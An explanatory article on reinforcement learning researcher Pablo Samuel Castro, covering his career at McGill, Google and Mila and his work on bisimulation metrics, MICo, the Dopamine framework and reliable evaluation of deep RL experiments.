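# Pablo Samuel Castro: education, career and research

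## Who is Pablo Samuel Castro, and how did his career run?

Pablo Samuel Castro is a computer scientist from Quito, Ecuador, who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring the most reward over time. He is a research scientist in Montreal at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. His profile at Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, also lists him as an adjunct professor in the Department of Computer Science and Operations Research at the Université de Montréal and a Core Industry Member of Mila. By his own account he has worked at Google since 2012. He started as a software engineer and moved into research some years later.

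In *Tutorial 1*, a lesson he created for the online school Neuromatch Academy, Castro teaches reinforcement learning (RL) as a loop in which an agent observes the state of the world, picks an action, receives a reward, and uses that feedback to act better next time. For example, someone new to a city might need a good way to drive to work. Each point on the way is a state, each street leading out of it is an action, and the reward is minus the number of minutes spent. Suppose the avenue takes 5 minutes and ends at a bridge. On 80% of mornings the bridge is clear and the office is 10 minutes away; on the other 20% it is jammed and the office is 30 minutes away. The states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards make up a Markov decision process (MDP), provided that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, not on the earlier route. A policy is a rule for choosing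 a street in each state. The value function gives the total future reward the driver can expect from each state under a policy, with later rewards discounted. Without discounting, the expected reward for taking the avenue is −(5 + 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30) = −19. If rewards after the avenue are multiplied by 0.9, it is −(5 + 0.9 × 14) = −17.6. A back street that always takes 21 minutes is worse in both calculations, though it is faster on a jammed morning. The driver doesn't know these numbers at first and has to estimate them from experience. In problems with too many states to list, such as video games, a neural network can represent the policy or the value function, an approach called deep RL.

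### Quito, McGill and a job at CAE

Castro grew up in Quito and moved to Montreal after high school to study at McGill University. He also did his PhD there, in reinforcement learning (RL), under Doina Precup, an RL researcher, and Prakash Panangaden, a theoretical computer scientist. In his thesis work, he combined their fields to study when two states of a Markov decision process should count as equivalent. His short biographies give no years for his degrees, but he has said he was finishing the PhD "circa 2011".

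At some point he also worked as a software engineer at CAE, a Montreal company that makes flight simulators, though the evidence is thin. His entry on The Org, a website that collects company org charts, lists the job without dates. The notes to Cohere Labs' *Fireside Chat*, an interview with him by the AI researcher Sara Hooker, mention flight simulators as part of his "research journey", which fits a job at CAE, but they do not name the company.

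Castro probably worked at CAE before or during his graduate studies. This timing is inferred from *Tips for Interviewing at Google*, a post on his website, where he writes that Google was the only industry job he applied for as he finished his doctorate. Mila's biographies name no post between the PhD and Google. There may well have been none, since a hiring process and a move could fill the gap between finishing the PhD "circa 2011" and starting at Google in 2012.

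### Software engineering at Google

Castro was set on becoming an academic, but the academic job market was very bad when he finished, and he applied to Google at the suggestion of one of his two supervisors. He is positive that he would have failed the interviews if he had taken them the day he applied. To prepare, he worked through old problems from an online programming competition until he could write C++ programs from scratch that compiled and ran, and he went back to his undergraduate algorithms textbook.

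In one interview, Castro began building his own data structure, and the interviewer asked why he did not just use a map, a standard tool for looking up values by key. Castro said he did not know what a map was. The interviewer explained the syntax on the board, Castro finished the problem, and Google offered him a job in its Pittsburgh office.

He spent his first years at the company working on products. According to the notes for LA PIPA Studios' podcast interview *Pablo Samuel Castro · Research Software Developer Google // Bedrock @ LAPIPA_Studios* (2022), he worked on the Ads and Chrome teams before he joined Google Brain, and there he developed and applied large-scale machine learning "to difficult problems, addressing both theory and practice". The public record does not make clear how long he spent on each team, what he built, or when he left Pittsburgh for Montreal.

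### Google Brain and Google DeepMind

Castro nearly left Google for Shopify, the Canadian e-commerce company. He prepared for its interviews using the same methods and received an offer, but turned it down because Google Brain, Google's deep learning research group, had invited him to join. Joining Google Brain was the turning point of his career, since it brought him back to the research he had trained for. He does not give the year he moved, but by his February 2022 interview with LA PIPA Studios he was already at Google Brain in Montreal, working mostly on reinforcement learning and on machine learning for music and creativity.

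In 2023 Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Castro's job seems to have changed little. KHIPU's *Pablo Samuel Castro*, a speaker biography from his Google Brain period, lists his focus as fundamental RL research and "Machine Learning and Creativity". A biography that Mila had online by April 2024 places him at Google DeepMind with the same title and the same focus on fundamental RL, but doesn't mention creativity. The omission is only weak evidence that his focus changed, although it fits the direction of his later papers.

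The same two biographies list his time at Google as over ten years and over eleven years, and both figures fit a start in 2012. Mila's current profile still has "over eleven years", but that phrase is more than two and a half years old, so counting back from today would give too late a start date. Counting from 2012, he has been at Google for about fourteen years.

### From software developer to research scientist

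For much of his time in research, Castro had a programmer's job title. He was a "Staff Research Software Developer" when the podcast TWIML AI interviewed him for *Music & AI Plus A Geometric Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, an episode about his papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The directory Podchaser calls him a "Staff Research Software Engineer" in its notes on another interview. The difference between the two titles is unimportant, and Castro himself uses SWE, Google's abbreviation for a software engineer.

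The important distinction is between software engineers and research scientists, whom Google hires for separate roles. Castro says in his post that he knows the scientist role best after his own, though he had conducted only a few interviews for it. The two roles overlap. Candidates for scientist posts also have to pass coding interviews, and Castro recalls recommending against one who was very strong on theory but coded poorly. Castro himself wrote research papers and presented them at the field's leading conferences while employed as a software engineer at Google Brain.

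He has since moved from a developer title to a research scientist title. Mila's biography still listed him as "staff research Software Developer" in April 2024, and by July 2025 the French version of his Mila profile listed him as "chercheur scientifique", or research scientist. His title, or at least Mila's record of it, changed between those dates. The notes for LatinX in AI's *Fundamental Reinforcement Learning, conoce el trabajo de Pablo Samuel Castro (Google Brain)* (2024), a podcast episode of 9 August 2024, may not narrow that range. They use the developer title, but they also place him in "Google Brain (Google DeepMind)", in words very close to those of his old KHIPU biography, so they may simply repeat an out-of-date text.

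Neither Castro nor Google has given a public reason for the change. Mila described his work the same way before and after it, as fundamental RL research at Google DeepMind in Montreal. This suggests that he took a title matching the work he was already doing rather than starting a new job.

His present grade is also uncertain, though "Staff" is the best-supported answer. Mila lists him as a staff research scientist, while The Org has "Senior Staff", which is one step higher at Google. Mila is the better source because he belongs to it, whereas The Org's entry has "Senior Software Engineer" at the top and "Senior Staff Research Scientist" in the text below, and locates him in Ottawa. Still, Mila's sentence about his grade comes directly after the one with the outdated count of years, so it may predate a promotion.

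### Mila and the Université de Montréal

Mila is a research institute whose members include professors and students from several universities, chiefly the Université de Montréal and McGill. A Core Industry Member is a member whose main employer is a company. Mila's profile of Castro does not describe the duties of the position, but it lists six students he currently supervises: one master's student and three doctoral students at the Université de Montréal, and two doctoral students at McGill. Castro is the second adviser to four of them. He appears to be the principal supervisor of the other two, who are both at the Université de Montréal. An older version of the profile, from when he was a software developer, lists only three students, two of whom had another principal supervisor.

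Castro is an adjunct professor at the Université de Montréal. Adjunct professors at Canadian universities usually have a main job elsewhere and do less teaching and administrative work than regular professors. In a research department, the post is useful mainly because it lets an outside scientist supervise graduate students. This would explain why the students for whom he seems to be the principal supervisor are at the Université de Montréal, while at McGill he appears only alongside another supervisor.

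Mila's French profile lists Castro as "professeur associé" in the heading and "professeur adjoint" in the text below. "Professeur associé" is the usual term for an adjunct at the Université de Montréal, though it resembles the English "associate professor". "Professeur adjoint" normally means an assistant professor, which is a regular full-time post. It appears to be a mistranslation of "adjunct", since Castro's full-time job is at Google.

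### Work for other researchers

Mila and KHIPU both describe Castro as a regular advocate for increasing the representation of "LatinX" researchers, meaning those who come from Latin America or have roots there. His biographies use nearly the same wording, so it is presumably his own. A self-description is weak evidence, but some specific activities support this one.

His best-documented work of this kind is his teaching for KHIPU, a nonprofit that brings AI researchers from across Latin America together with leading international scientists for advanced training and collaboration. Its main event is a meeting of several days, next planned for April 2027 at the University of São Paulo. KHIPU listed Castro as a speaker when it announced its 2023 meeting, and its report on the outcomes of that meeting includes him among those who taught (KHIPU, 2025). The programme covered fundamentals, practicals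 and advanced topics, with other sessions on subjects such as image generation and neural networks for graphs. Castro is not among the four members KHIPU lists on its board of directors.

He has also taught in Spanish in his home city, Quito, where he gave an introduction to transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, at a meeting of RIIAA. RIIAA connects AI researchers in Mexico and the rest of Latin America with colleagues abroad. In 2024, LatinX in AI interviewed him for the first episode of a series on AI institutes and startups in Latin America and the people who lead them.

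Castro also offers career help that isn't aimed at a particular region. He writes that he has conducted hundreds of job interviews at Google, run dozens of workshops to prepare people for them, and sat on a hiring committee, which reads candidates' files and makes recommendations without meeting them. In a post based on this experience, he advises candidates to think aloud and start with a naive solution, because interviewers have to write down evidence of good performance and can't do so if the candidate is silent. Companion posts cover writing a résumé and reviewing conference papers.

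That post is also his fullest written account of his career, and most of the dates and motives in this chronology come from it. Spoken accounts include the Cohere Labs conversation with Hooker, which is about his research path, and interviews with LA PIPA Studios (about 38 minutes) and LatinX in AI (about 44 minutes).

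## What is bisimulation, and what did he contribute to it?

Bisimulation is a strict test of whether two states of a Markov decision process (MDP) are equivalent. For every action, the two states must give the same reward and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. Both bisimulation and the distance between states derived from it came from other researchers. Between 2006 and 2021, Castro worked on making that distance easier to compute and more useful to a learning agent.

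### The McGill lab

Castro began this work in McGill's Reasoning and Learning Lab. Panangaden, one of his supervisors, had co-written a 1999 paper on distances between probabilistic processes. In 2004, Panangaden, Precup and their doctoral student Norm Ferns extended the idea to MDPs. Ferns developed it further in a doctoral thesis, *State-Similarity Metrics for Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (2007).

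Castro's master's thesis, *Bayesian exploration in Markov decision processes* (2007), is about when an agent should try something new, not about bisimulation. For example, a student who knows one route to school can keep using it or risk being late to look for a faster one. In the Bayesian approach, the agent keeps a probability estimate of how the world works and treats it as part of its state, so it can weigh what it would learn from an action against the reward it might give up. An optimal policy of this kind exists, but computing it is infeasible because the tree of possible future experiences is infinite.

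The thesis has three approximations, all using random sampling. One combines linear programming with Q-learning, a standard way to learn the values of actions. It had already appeared in Castro and Precup's *Using Linear Programming for Bayesian Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Another comes with a proof that its decisions are nearly optimal, and the last gives better answers the longer it runs.

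Castro's 2011 doctoral thesis is titled *On planning, prediction and knowledge transfer in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, according to his 2019 paper *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*.

### From an equivalence to a distance

Robin Milner and David Park developed bisimulation in the 1970s and 1980s in concurrency theory, the study of systems that run at the same time and interact. In his Strachey Lecture, *From bisimulation to representation learning via metrics* (2024), Panangaden explained the idea with two vending machines that each take a cup and £1 and dispense tea or coffee. One lets the customer choose after paying, while the other makes the choice internally. Both can produce exactly the same sequences of events, but bisimulation distinguishes them because, after payment, only the first can still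 dispense either drink.

Givan, Dean and Greig adapted the definition to MDPs in 2003. Suppose we sort all the states into classes. The sorting is a bisimulation relation if any two states s and t in the same class meet two conditions for every action a:

- R(s,a) = R(t,a), meaning that the immediate rewards are equal.
- P(s,a)(C) = P(t,a)(C) for every class C, meaning that the total probability of landing in each class is equal.

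Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relation puts them in the same class. Castro's example is a maze with an exact copy stacked on top of it, where each move puts the agent on one of the two levels at random. The second level doubles the number of states, but each cell is bisimilar to its copy, so a planner can merge the two levels without losing anything.

The trouble is that the test is all or nothing. If one reward changes by 0.001, two equivalent states stop being equivalent, and probabilities estimated from data will almost never match exactly. Ferns, Precup and Panangaden therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer with a distance, the bisimulation metric:

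d(s,t) = max over actions a of [ |R(s,a) − R(t,a)| + γ × K(P(s,a), P(t,a)) ]

Here γ is the discount factor and K is the Kantorovich distance between the two next-state distributions, also known as the Wasserstein or earth mover's distance. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the states, K is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance d it travels. Suppose one road leads to a clear bridge with probability 0.8 and a jammed one with probability 0.2, while another road has probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the clear and jammed states are 10 apart, at least 0.2 of the probability has to move across that gap, so K = 0.2 × 10 = 2.

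The formula has d on both sides, since K depends on d. One can solve it by starting with a distance of zero everywhere and applying the formula repeatedly. Each round shrinks the largest remaining error by at least a factor of γ, so the estimates converge to a single answer. This distance is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and the optimal values of two states differ by at most the distance between them: |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s,t). This bound is the main reason to want such a metric, because it lets a planner merge nearby states with a known limit on the error.

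### Why the metric is pessimistic

One example has two states, s and t, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9. Every action leaves the state unchanged. Action a gives a reward of 1 in both states, and action b gives a reward of 0 in s and 0.5 in t.

An optimal agent always chooses a and collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from either state. But the metric takes the maximum over actions, and b gives the larger difference. Since the next states are again s and t for certain, the Kantorovich distance between them is d(s,t). So d = 0.5 + 0.9d, which gives d = 5. The optimal values differ by 0, so the bound of 5 is true but useless. The metric separates two states that are equally good and call for the same behaviour, because of an action that an optimal agent would never take.

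Castro calls this pessimism. It has no upper limit, because increasing the difference between b's two rewards increases d without changing the optimal values, as long as both rewards stay below 1.

An earlier fix by Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, called lax bisimulation, allows an action in one state to match a differently named action in the other. This helps when two states have equally good actions under different labels, but not here, because the closest match for b in s is still b in t, half a point away. The lax distance is therefore also 5.

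Castro's solution was to compare states only under the policy the agent follows. If the policy is always to choose a, the formula becomes d = 0 + 0.9d, so d = 0. However, the guarantee now covers only that policy's values, and the distances change if the agent changes its policy.

### The McGill papers, 2006 to 2010

Castro's first paper on the metric, *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (2006), aimed to make it faster to compute. Each round of the calculation requires solving a transport problem for each pair of states and each action, or about 38,000 problems for a small grid world with 196 states and two actions. Ferns, Castro and colleagues replaced each distribution with a handful of random samples. The transport problem then becomes one of pairing two equal lists of samples so that the total distance between pairs is as small as possible, which a standard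 algorithm solves quickly. They proved that the result converges to the true metric as the number of samples grows.

They tested the method on four small problems, with ten samples per state and action. Exact computation failed on the two larger grids, which had 100 and 196 states, while sampling finished both. With γ = 0.9, sampling took about 40 minutes and 1.8 megabytes of memory on the 196-state grid. On the smallest grid, sampling was slower than exact computation, at 85 seconds against 41, partly because they averaged 30 runs. When they used the distances to merge states, the value estimates were almost as good as those from the exact metric. But 196 states is still tiny, and although Castro derived a bound in his doctoral thesis on how many samples the method needs, he later called that number "still prohibitive".

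The next paper, *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2009), dealt with agents that cannot see the state directly and must infer it from observations. In it, Castro, Panangaden and Precup compared bisimulation with trace equivalence, under which two states match if every fixed sequence of actions gives the same probabilities of observations. They showed that how the two notions relate depends on how much the agent can observe and what kind of observations it receives.

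Castro gave an example of why this matters in a 2011 talk at McGill, *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. Two states have identical predictions for every action sequence chosen in advance, yet their optimal values are γ/(1 − γ) and 0.6γ/(1 − γ), or 9 and 5.4 when γ = 0.9. An agent that can react to what it learns along the way does better from one state than from the other, but predictions for fixed action sequences don't show this difference. The problem arises when the agent updates its beliefs using information that the predictions leave out, and Castro found that bisimulation remains reliable even in that case.

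In *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs* (2010), Castro and Precup used the metric to copy actions from a small, solved task to a larger one. The distances between the two tasks' states determine which actions to copy. The standard metric did this poorly because it is pessimistic. It can place well-matched states far apart because of an action that neither policy would take. Less pessimistic variants transferred actions better. Transfer also improved when it included courses of action lasting several steps as well as single actions. The paper also gives guarantees on the quality of the copied policy.

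### Deterministic problems and neural networks

Castro was at Google Brain by 2019, when his paper formally defined the policy-specific metric. He called it on-policy bisimulation, or π-bisimulation, after the usual symbol for a policy. He proved that it bounds the difference between two states' values under that policy, as the original metric does for optimal values.

To make the metric practical, he restricted the problem to deterministic MDPs, where each action in a state has only one possible outcome. The Kantorovich distance is then the distance between the two next states, so there is no transport problem to solve. The on-policy version simplifies in this way only if the policy is also deterministic.

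This let Castro compute the original metric from experience alone. His algorithm starts every distance at zero, then repeatedly samples a pair of transitions under the same action and raises the estimate for that pair of states whenever the formula gives a larger number. In the example above, successive samples of action b raise the estimate from 0 to 0.5, then 0.95, then 1.355, approaching 5. Samples of action a leave it unchanged. Castro proved that the estimates converge to the true metric if every valid pair of transitions has some chance of being sampled.

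For problems with too many states to list, he trained a neural network to estimate the distance between two states from their descriptions. He first tried it on a 31-state grid, where he could check the answers, and it learned a reasonable approximation even after he added noise to the agent's coordinates. He then applied it to trained agents playing the Atari games Space Invaders, Pong and Asterix. In Space Invaders, the distance from the opening frame was low at the start of each level and peaked when an alien was destroyed. The most distant frames were typically those where the agent was about to die.

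The Atari test is suggestive but limited. Castro had no exact metric to compare the distances against, and he did not test whether they helped an agent play better. He also had to use agents trained without the random action delays that researchers often add to these games, because his method did not cover chance outcomes.

### The policy similarity metric

Even under a good policy, comparing rewards can be the wrong way to judge how similar two states are. Suppose action a gave a reward of 1 in s and 2 in t, and remained the best choice in both. The on-policy distance d would be 1 + 0.9d, so d = 10, even though the agent should do the same thing in both states.

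*Contrastive Behavioral Similarity Embeddings for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which Castro co-wrote with Agarwal, Machado and Bellemare, removed rewards from the formula. Its policy similarity metric adds the difference between the optimal policies in the two states to the discounted Kantorovich distance between the next states under those policies. In the altered example, the metric is 0.

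They also proved a guarantee for transfer. Suppose an agent in a new task copies the optimal action from the most similar state of an old task. The total discounted mismatch between its behaviour and the optimal policy is, on average, at most (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) times the distance between its starting state and that state's match. With γ = 0.9 the multiplier is 19, so the guarantee is informative only when the distance is below about 0.53. An agent also can't use this scheme directly, because computing the metric requires the optimal policy for the new task.

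The researchers computed the metric on training tasks and used it to train a neural network to give similar internal descriptions to states that call for similar behaviour. One test was a simple game in which a block has to jump over an obstacle at exactly the right moment. The game has 286 versions, which combine 26 obstacle positions with 11 floor heights. The researchers trained the agent on 18 versions and tested it on the other 268. The training versions were spread widely, bunched narrowly or chosen at random. The table gives the average share of test versions the agent solved when training also included random changes to how the images looked.

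| Training method | Wide | Narrow | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image changes alone | 50.7% | 33.7% | 71.3% |
| With on-policy bisimulation | 41.4% | 17.4% | 33.4% |
| With policy similarity | 87.0% | 52.4% | 83.4% |

Castro's earlier metric made the results worse in all three cases, which supports the argument for dropping rewards. The new metric was less reliable without the image changes. In the narrow case, training with it but without those changes solved only 9.3% of the test versions, compared with 17.9% for a method that transferred actions using bisimulation.

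### MICo

The restriction to deterministic problems remained a serious limitation. *MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) removed it by changing the distance. Tyler Kastner was then Panangaden's student at McGill, and Panangaden and Mark Rowland of DeepMind were also authors. Kastner writes in his master's thesis, *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning* (2022), that he did most of the theory and Castro did most of the experiments.

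MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings". A coupling is a way to pair outcomes from two distributions, like a plan for moving the sand. The Kantorovich distance requires a search for the cheapest coupling. MICo skips the search: it draws one next state from each distribution independently and takes the average distance between them. For a policy π, the formula is:

U(x,y) = |Rπ(x) − Rπ(y)| + γ × the average of U(x′,y′)

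In the bridge example, independent draws give one clear bridge and one jammed bridge with probability 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.44. If the distance from each bridge state to itself is zero, the average distance is 4.4, compared with 2 under the plan that minimizes it. MICo therefore overstates the difference, but an agent can estimate the MICo distance from ordinary experience. The agent takes two remembered transitions, adds the difference in rewards to its discounted estimate of the distance between the next states, and moves its estimate for the original pair towards the result. RL agents already use the same kind of update to learn values. Castro and his co-authors proved that the estimates converge to the MICo distance when rewards depend only on the state and the agent keeps updating every pair.

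Calculating MICo exactly also takes less computation. The work grows with the fourth power of the number of states, rather than the fifth power times the number of actions. For 100 states and 4 actions, that is roughly a 400-fold reduction. MICo also keeps the guarantee that two states' values under the policy differ by no more than their distance.

A state can therefore be at a non-zero distance from itself. Two independent mornings on the first road have different bridge conditions with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, so the average distance between the outcomes is 3.2. The coupling that minimizes this average would match clear with clear and jammed with jammed, reducing it to zero. Castro and colleagues call a distance that allows non-zero self-distances a diffuse metric.

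This creates a problem for a neural network, because the usual distance between a representation and itself is always zero. They therefore let the length of a representation encode the self-distance, and the angle between two representations encode what is left after subtracting half of each state's self-distance. This reduced distance is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as the difference in the states' values. In one two-state counterexample, the values differ by about 1.8 but the reduced distance is only 1.29. In randomly generated MDPs, however, the reduced distance was on average above the difference in values, and closer to it than either the full MICo distance or on-policy bisimulation.

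For the Atari benchmark, they added MICo as an extra training objective to five existing agents and ran each on 60 games, five times per game. The overall score improved for all five. Because this test compared the same agents with and without MICo, it is much stronger evidence of usefulness than the 2019 Atari test. The method took some tuning, with the extra objective weighted at 0.5 in three of the agents but only 0.01 in the other two. MICo also improved a standard agent's performance on 12 simulated control tasks learned from images.

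### Costs and limits in later work

Researchers still use these metrics. For example, *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) builds on Castro's on-policy version to guide exploration. But later work gives reasons to doubt how much the metrics themselves contribute.

The most direct test is *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (Luo, Ni, Precup and colleagues, 2025), which compared five metric-based methods, including MICo, across 370 task configurations with distractions such as random noise or moving backgrounds. Isolated from the rest of each method, the metric objective gave only a marginal benefit in filtering out distractions. One leading method succeeded largely because it predicted its own future representations and rescaled them. MICo has a particular weakness here, since its non-zero self-distances mean that two views of the same situation with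 different backgrounds need not be at distance zero. These were control tasks rather than Atari games, so the results do not overturn the Atari gains, but they weaken the case that the metric will help elsewhere.

*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) identifies cases that on-policy bisimulation cannot distinguish, and proposes comparing state-action pairs instead of states. Averaging is one way such cases can arise. Suppose a policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. In one state the actions give rewards of 1 and 0, and in another both give 0.5. The average reward is the same, so if the next states also match, the metric puts the two states at distance zero.

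Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe the original metric as computationally demanding and overly pessimistic. They also point out that nearly all such metrics in practice require discounting, with γ below 1. In the two-state example, setting γ = 1 turns the original formula into d = 0.5 + d, which no finite number satisfies, and the formula for the policy of always choosing a into d = d, which every number satisfies. Zurek and colleagues get a unique answer by defining the distance as the value of a game in which one player picks actions to expose a difference between two states and the other tries to match them. This distance can still be infinite, and they work out which kinds of MDP keep it finite.

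## What did he build and study at Google Brain?

Between about 2018 and 2022, alongside his bisimulation research at Google Brain, Castro wrote software for other researchers to build on, studied how far they could trust their experiments, and helped apply RL outside simulations. He did much of this with Marc Bellemare, who led the RL team in Montreal and had earlier helped create the Atari benchmark.

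### Dopamine

By 2018, deep RL agents had become complicated software. The deep Q-network (DQN), a landmark agent from 2015, uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action from the game screen. It also needs a store of past experience and a second, slower-changing copy of the network that supplies learning targets. One popular implementation spread all this over six modules, which researchers had to understand before changing anything. Researchers were also struggling to reproduce each other's results.

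Castro and his colleagues responded with *Dopamine* (2018), a deliberately small framework. Castro was the paper's lead author, with Subhodeep Moitra, Carles Gelada, Saurabh Kumar and Bellemare. The first version had 12 files and a little over 2,000 lines of Python, with automated tests covering more than 98% of the code. They designed it for teaching and for trying out new algorithms, where people often rewrite code and throw much of it away. They accepted that large comparisons of many agents would need more complex software.

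Dopamine included four agents:

- DQN.
- C51, which predicts probabilities for 51 possible levels of future reward instead of a single average.
- IQN, which also predicts a distribution of rewards but in a more flexible form.
- A simplified version of Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN. Dopamine kept the three that Rainbow's creators had found most important.

Castro and his co-authors ran each of the four agents five times on 60 Atari games, all with the same settings. They released the results and trained networks, so other researchers did not have to repeat the 1,200 training runs. The settings affected how the agents ranked. In the game Seaquest, C51 was far ahead under the agents' published settings, but IQN led under the common ones. Among other changes, the common settings made the game sometimes repeat the agent's previous action, so that an agent could not succeed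 by memorizing a sequence of moves.

Castro used Dopamine in several later projects, including the MICo experiments. This shows that it suited his own group, but not how widely others adopted it. The first version supported only Atari games and value-based agents, and ran on a single graphics processor (GPU).

### Small experiments and the cost of Atari

In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) estimated that producing the evidence for Rainbow took about 34,200 GPU hours, or 1,425 days, before any tuning. Training one agent on one Atari game took about five days on a Tesla P100, a specialized GPU, and the evidence covered 57 games with five runs each. The GPU cost about $6,000, or 19 times the average monthly minimum wage in South America outside Venezuela.

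The figure is only a rough guide, since it covers a single agent with five runs per game. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues noted in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that the Rainbow team reported only one run. But that team also tested six versions of Rainbow, each with one component missing. Training Rainbow and these six versions once per game would take 1,995 GPU days, so the figure is still the right order of magnitude.

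Johan Obando-Ceron and Castro argued that reviewers' insistence on benchmarks like Atari shut out newcomers from poorer communities while groups such as LatinX in AI were trying to bring them in. They tested whether the Rainbow team would have reached the same conclusions on problems that needed less computing power.

They used four classic control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and five games from MinAtar, which reduces Atari games to a 10-by-10 grid. The slowest control task took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, and a MinAtar game took 12 to 14 hours on a GPU. Like the Rainbow team, they added each of the six improvements to DQN separately, then removed each one from the full Rainbow agent. They ran every version 100 times on each control task and 10 times on each MinAtar game. The MinAtar runs for one agent would take 600 to 700 GPU hours, about a fiftieth of the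 Atari figure.

The results supported the main conclusion that combining all the components gives the best overall agent. But predicting a distribution of rewards, which had clearly helped on Atari, sometimes hurt performance. Adding it to DQN made DQN worse on the control task Acrobot and the MinAtar game Freeway, and removing it from Rainbow sometimes improved the results.

They also tested a different loss function, the formula that measures how bad a network's errors are. DQN normally uses the Huber loss, which limits the influence of very large errors. On every small task, the simpler mean squared error worked much better, sometimes well enough for plain DQN to beat full Rainbow. On 60 Atari games, mean squared error with Adam, a newer method for adjusting the network's weights, did far better than the original combination of Huber loss and an older method, RMSProp. With RMSProp, the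 Huber loss tended to do better, which explains why DQN's creators chose it.

Results on small problems may not carry over to large ones. In the paper, the loss-function result did, but the result about reward distributions did not. Small experiments are therefore a good way to find ideas worth testing, but they can't replace the larger test. Part of the inequality remains because, at five days per run, checking a single combination of loss and optimizer on 60 games with five runs each would take 1,500 GPU days, far beyond the budgets of the groups the paper was meant to help. Obando-Ceron and Castro asked researchers to use small problems as well as large ones, and reviewers to stop dismissing work on small problems. They also acknowledged that revisiting a discovery is much easier than making it.

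### How a few runs mislead

Tasks that need little compute can also be repeated many times. Obando-Ceron and Castro first ran each control task 10 times, but the results were too uncertain to support any conclusion, so they increased the number to 100. Researchers typically did only three to ten runs on Atari.

Rishabh Agarwal, Max Schwarzer, Castro, Aaron Courville and Bellemare measured how misleading results from only a few runs could be, in work that won an Outstanding Paper Award at NeurIPS 2021. They ran five published algorithms 100 times each on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows only two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small samples from those runs to see what a team with only a few runs might have reported.

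The reported scores depended heavily on luck. Published median scores were often well above or below what the larger experiment supported, and the algorithm DER was probably better than OTR, although OTR had the higher published score. Two sets of 100 runs of the same algorithm could still differ by 20% in their median scores. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that reliable medians on this benchmark would take 50 to 100 runs, too many for most research budgets.

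They proposed instead to get more information out of a few runs. Atari scores are usually scaled so that 0 is random play and 1 is an average human. Suppose an agent's eight scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 9.0. The mean is 11.8 ÷ 8 = 1.475, which is above human level even though seven of the eight scores are below it. The interquartile mean drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest: (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6) ÷ 4 = 0.45.

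The median of these scores is also 0.45, but it uses less of the data. If the three lowest scores fell to zero, the median would still be 0.45, while the interquartile mean would fall to 0.375. Because the interquartile mean averages half the runs, it also varies less from one experiment to the next, so researchers can detect a real improvement with fewer runs.

They also recommended reporting a range with every score. To get one, a researcher draws runs at random from those available for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the score could vary by chance. The method gave good 95% intervals with as few as 10 runs, but the intervals were too narrow with three. The team released a free software library, *rliable*, for these calculations.

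When they applied these methods to other benchmarks, many claims of progress looked doubtful. On a set of simulated control tasks, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones they had supposedly improved on. On Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games, one algorithm had only a 40–50% chance of outperforming another that its creators claimed it had surpassed.

The interquartile mean also has a drawback. An agent that fails completely on a quarter of its runs gets the same score as one that almost succeeds on them, if the middle half of the runs is the same. This matters to researchers who care about the failures. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommended also plotting the share of runs that exceed each possible score, and they left open which single measure is best. Researchers still cite the paper, for example in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

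### Learning without acting

In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Castro and two DeepMind researchers, Georg Ostrovski and Will Dabney, built an experiment for RL agents similar to a 1963 psychology experiment on kittens. Richard Held and Alan Hein had linked two kittens so that both saw the same things but only one controlled where they moved. Only the kitten in control developed normal vision.

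They trained two DQN-type agents with the same design on the same data in the same order, but only the active agent chose the actions that produced the data. The passive agent played only during tests, and it generally did much worse across 57 Atari games. After 100 million steps of training, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

The commuting example shows how this can happen. Suppose an agent wrongly believes that the back street takes 10 minutes. If the agent does the driving, it will try the back street, find that it takes 21 minutes and correct its estimate. A passive agent learns from a driver who almost always takes the avenue, so it has little evidence that its estimate is wrong and takes the back street when it drives.

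Scott Fujimoto and colleagues had already observed the effect in 2019. The new work tested explanations for it. One was that agents like DQN compound their errors by learning partly from their own predictions. But when the researchers gave the passive agent the active agent's learning targets, the gap narrowed only slightly, which showed that these errors worsened the problem but were not its main cause.

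The evidence pointed instead to the neural network's poor estimates for actions that are rare in its data. The passive agent did better when the active one took more random actions, which gave the passive agent a wider range of examples. It also did better when it shared more of the active agent's network, and it matched the active agent when it trained only the final layer itself. Letting it collect 10–20% of its training data itself greatly reduced the gap, and letting it collect half removed the gap.

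A harsher version of the test showed that passive learning can destroy a skill as well as fail to build one. The researchers took a trained agent, froze one copy to generate data, and kept training an identical copy on that data. The second copy began as a good player and saw the kind of data its own policy produced, yet its performance quickly collapsed in all but the easiest games.

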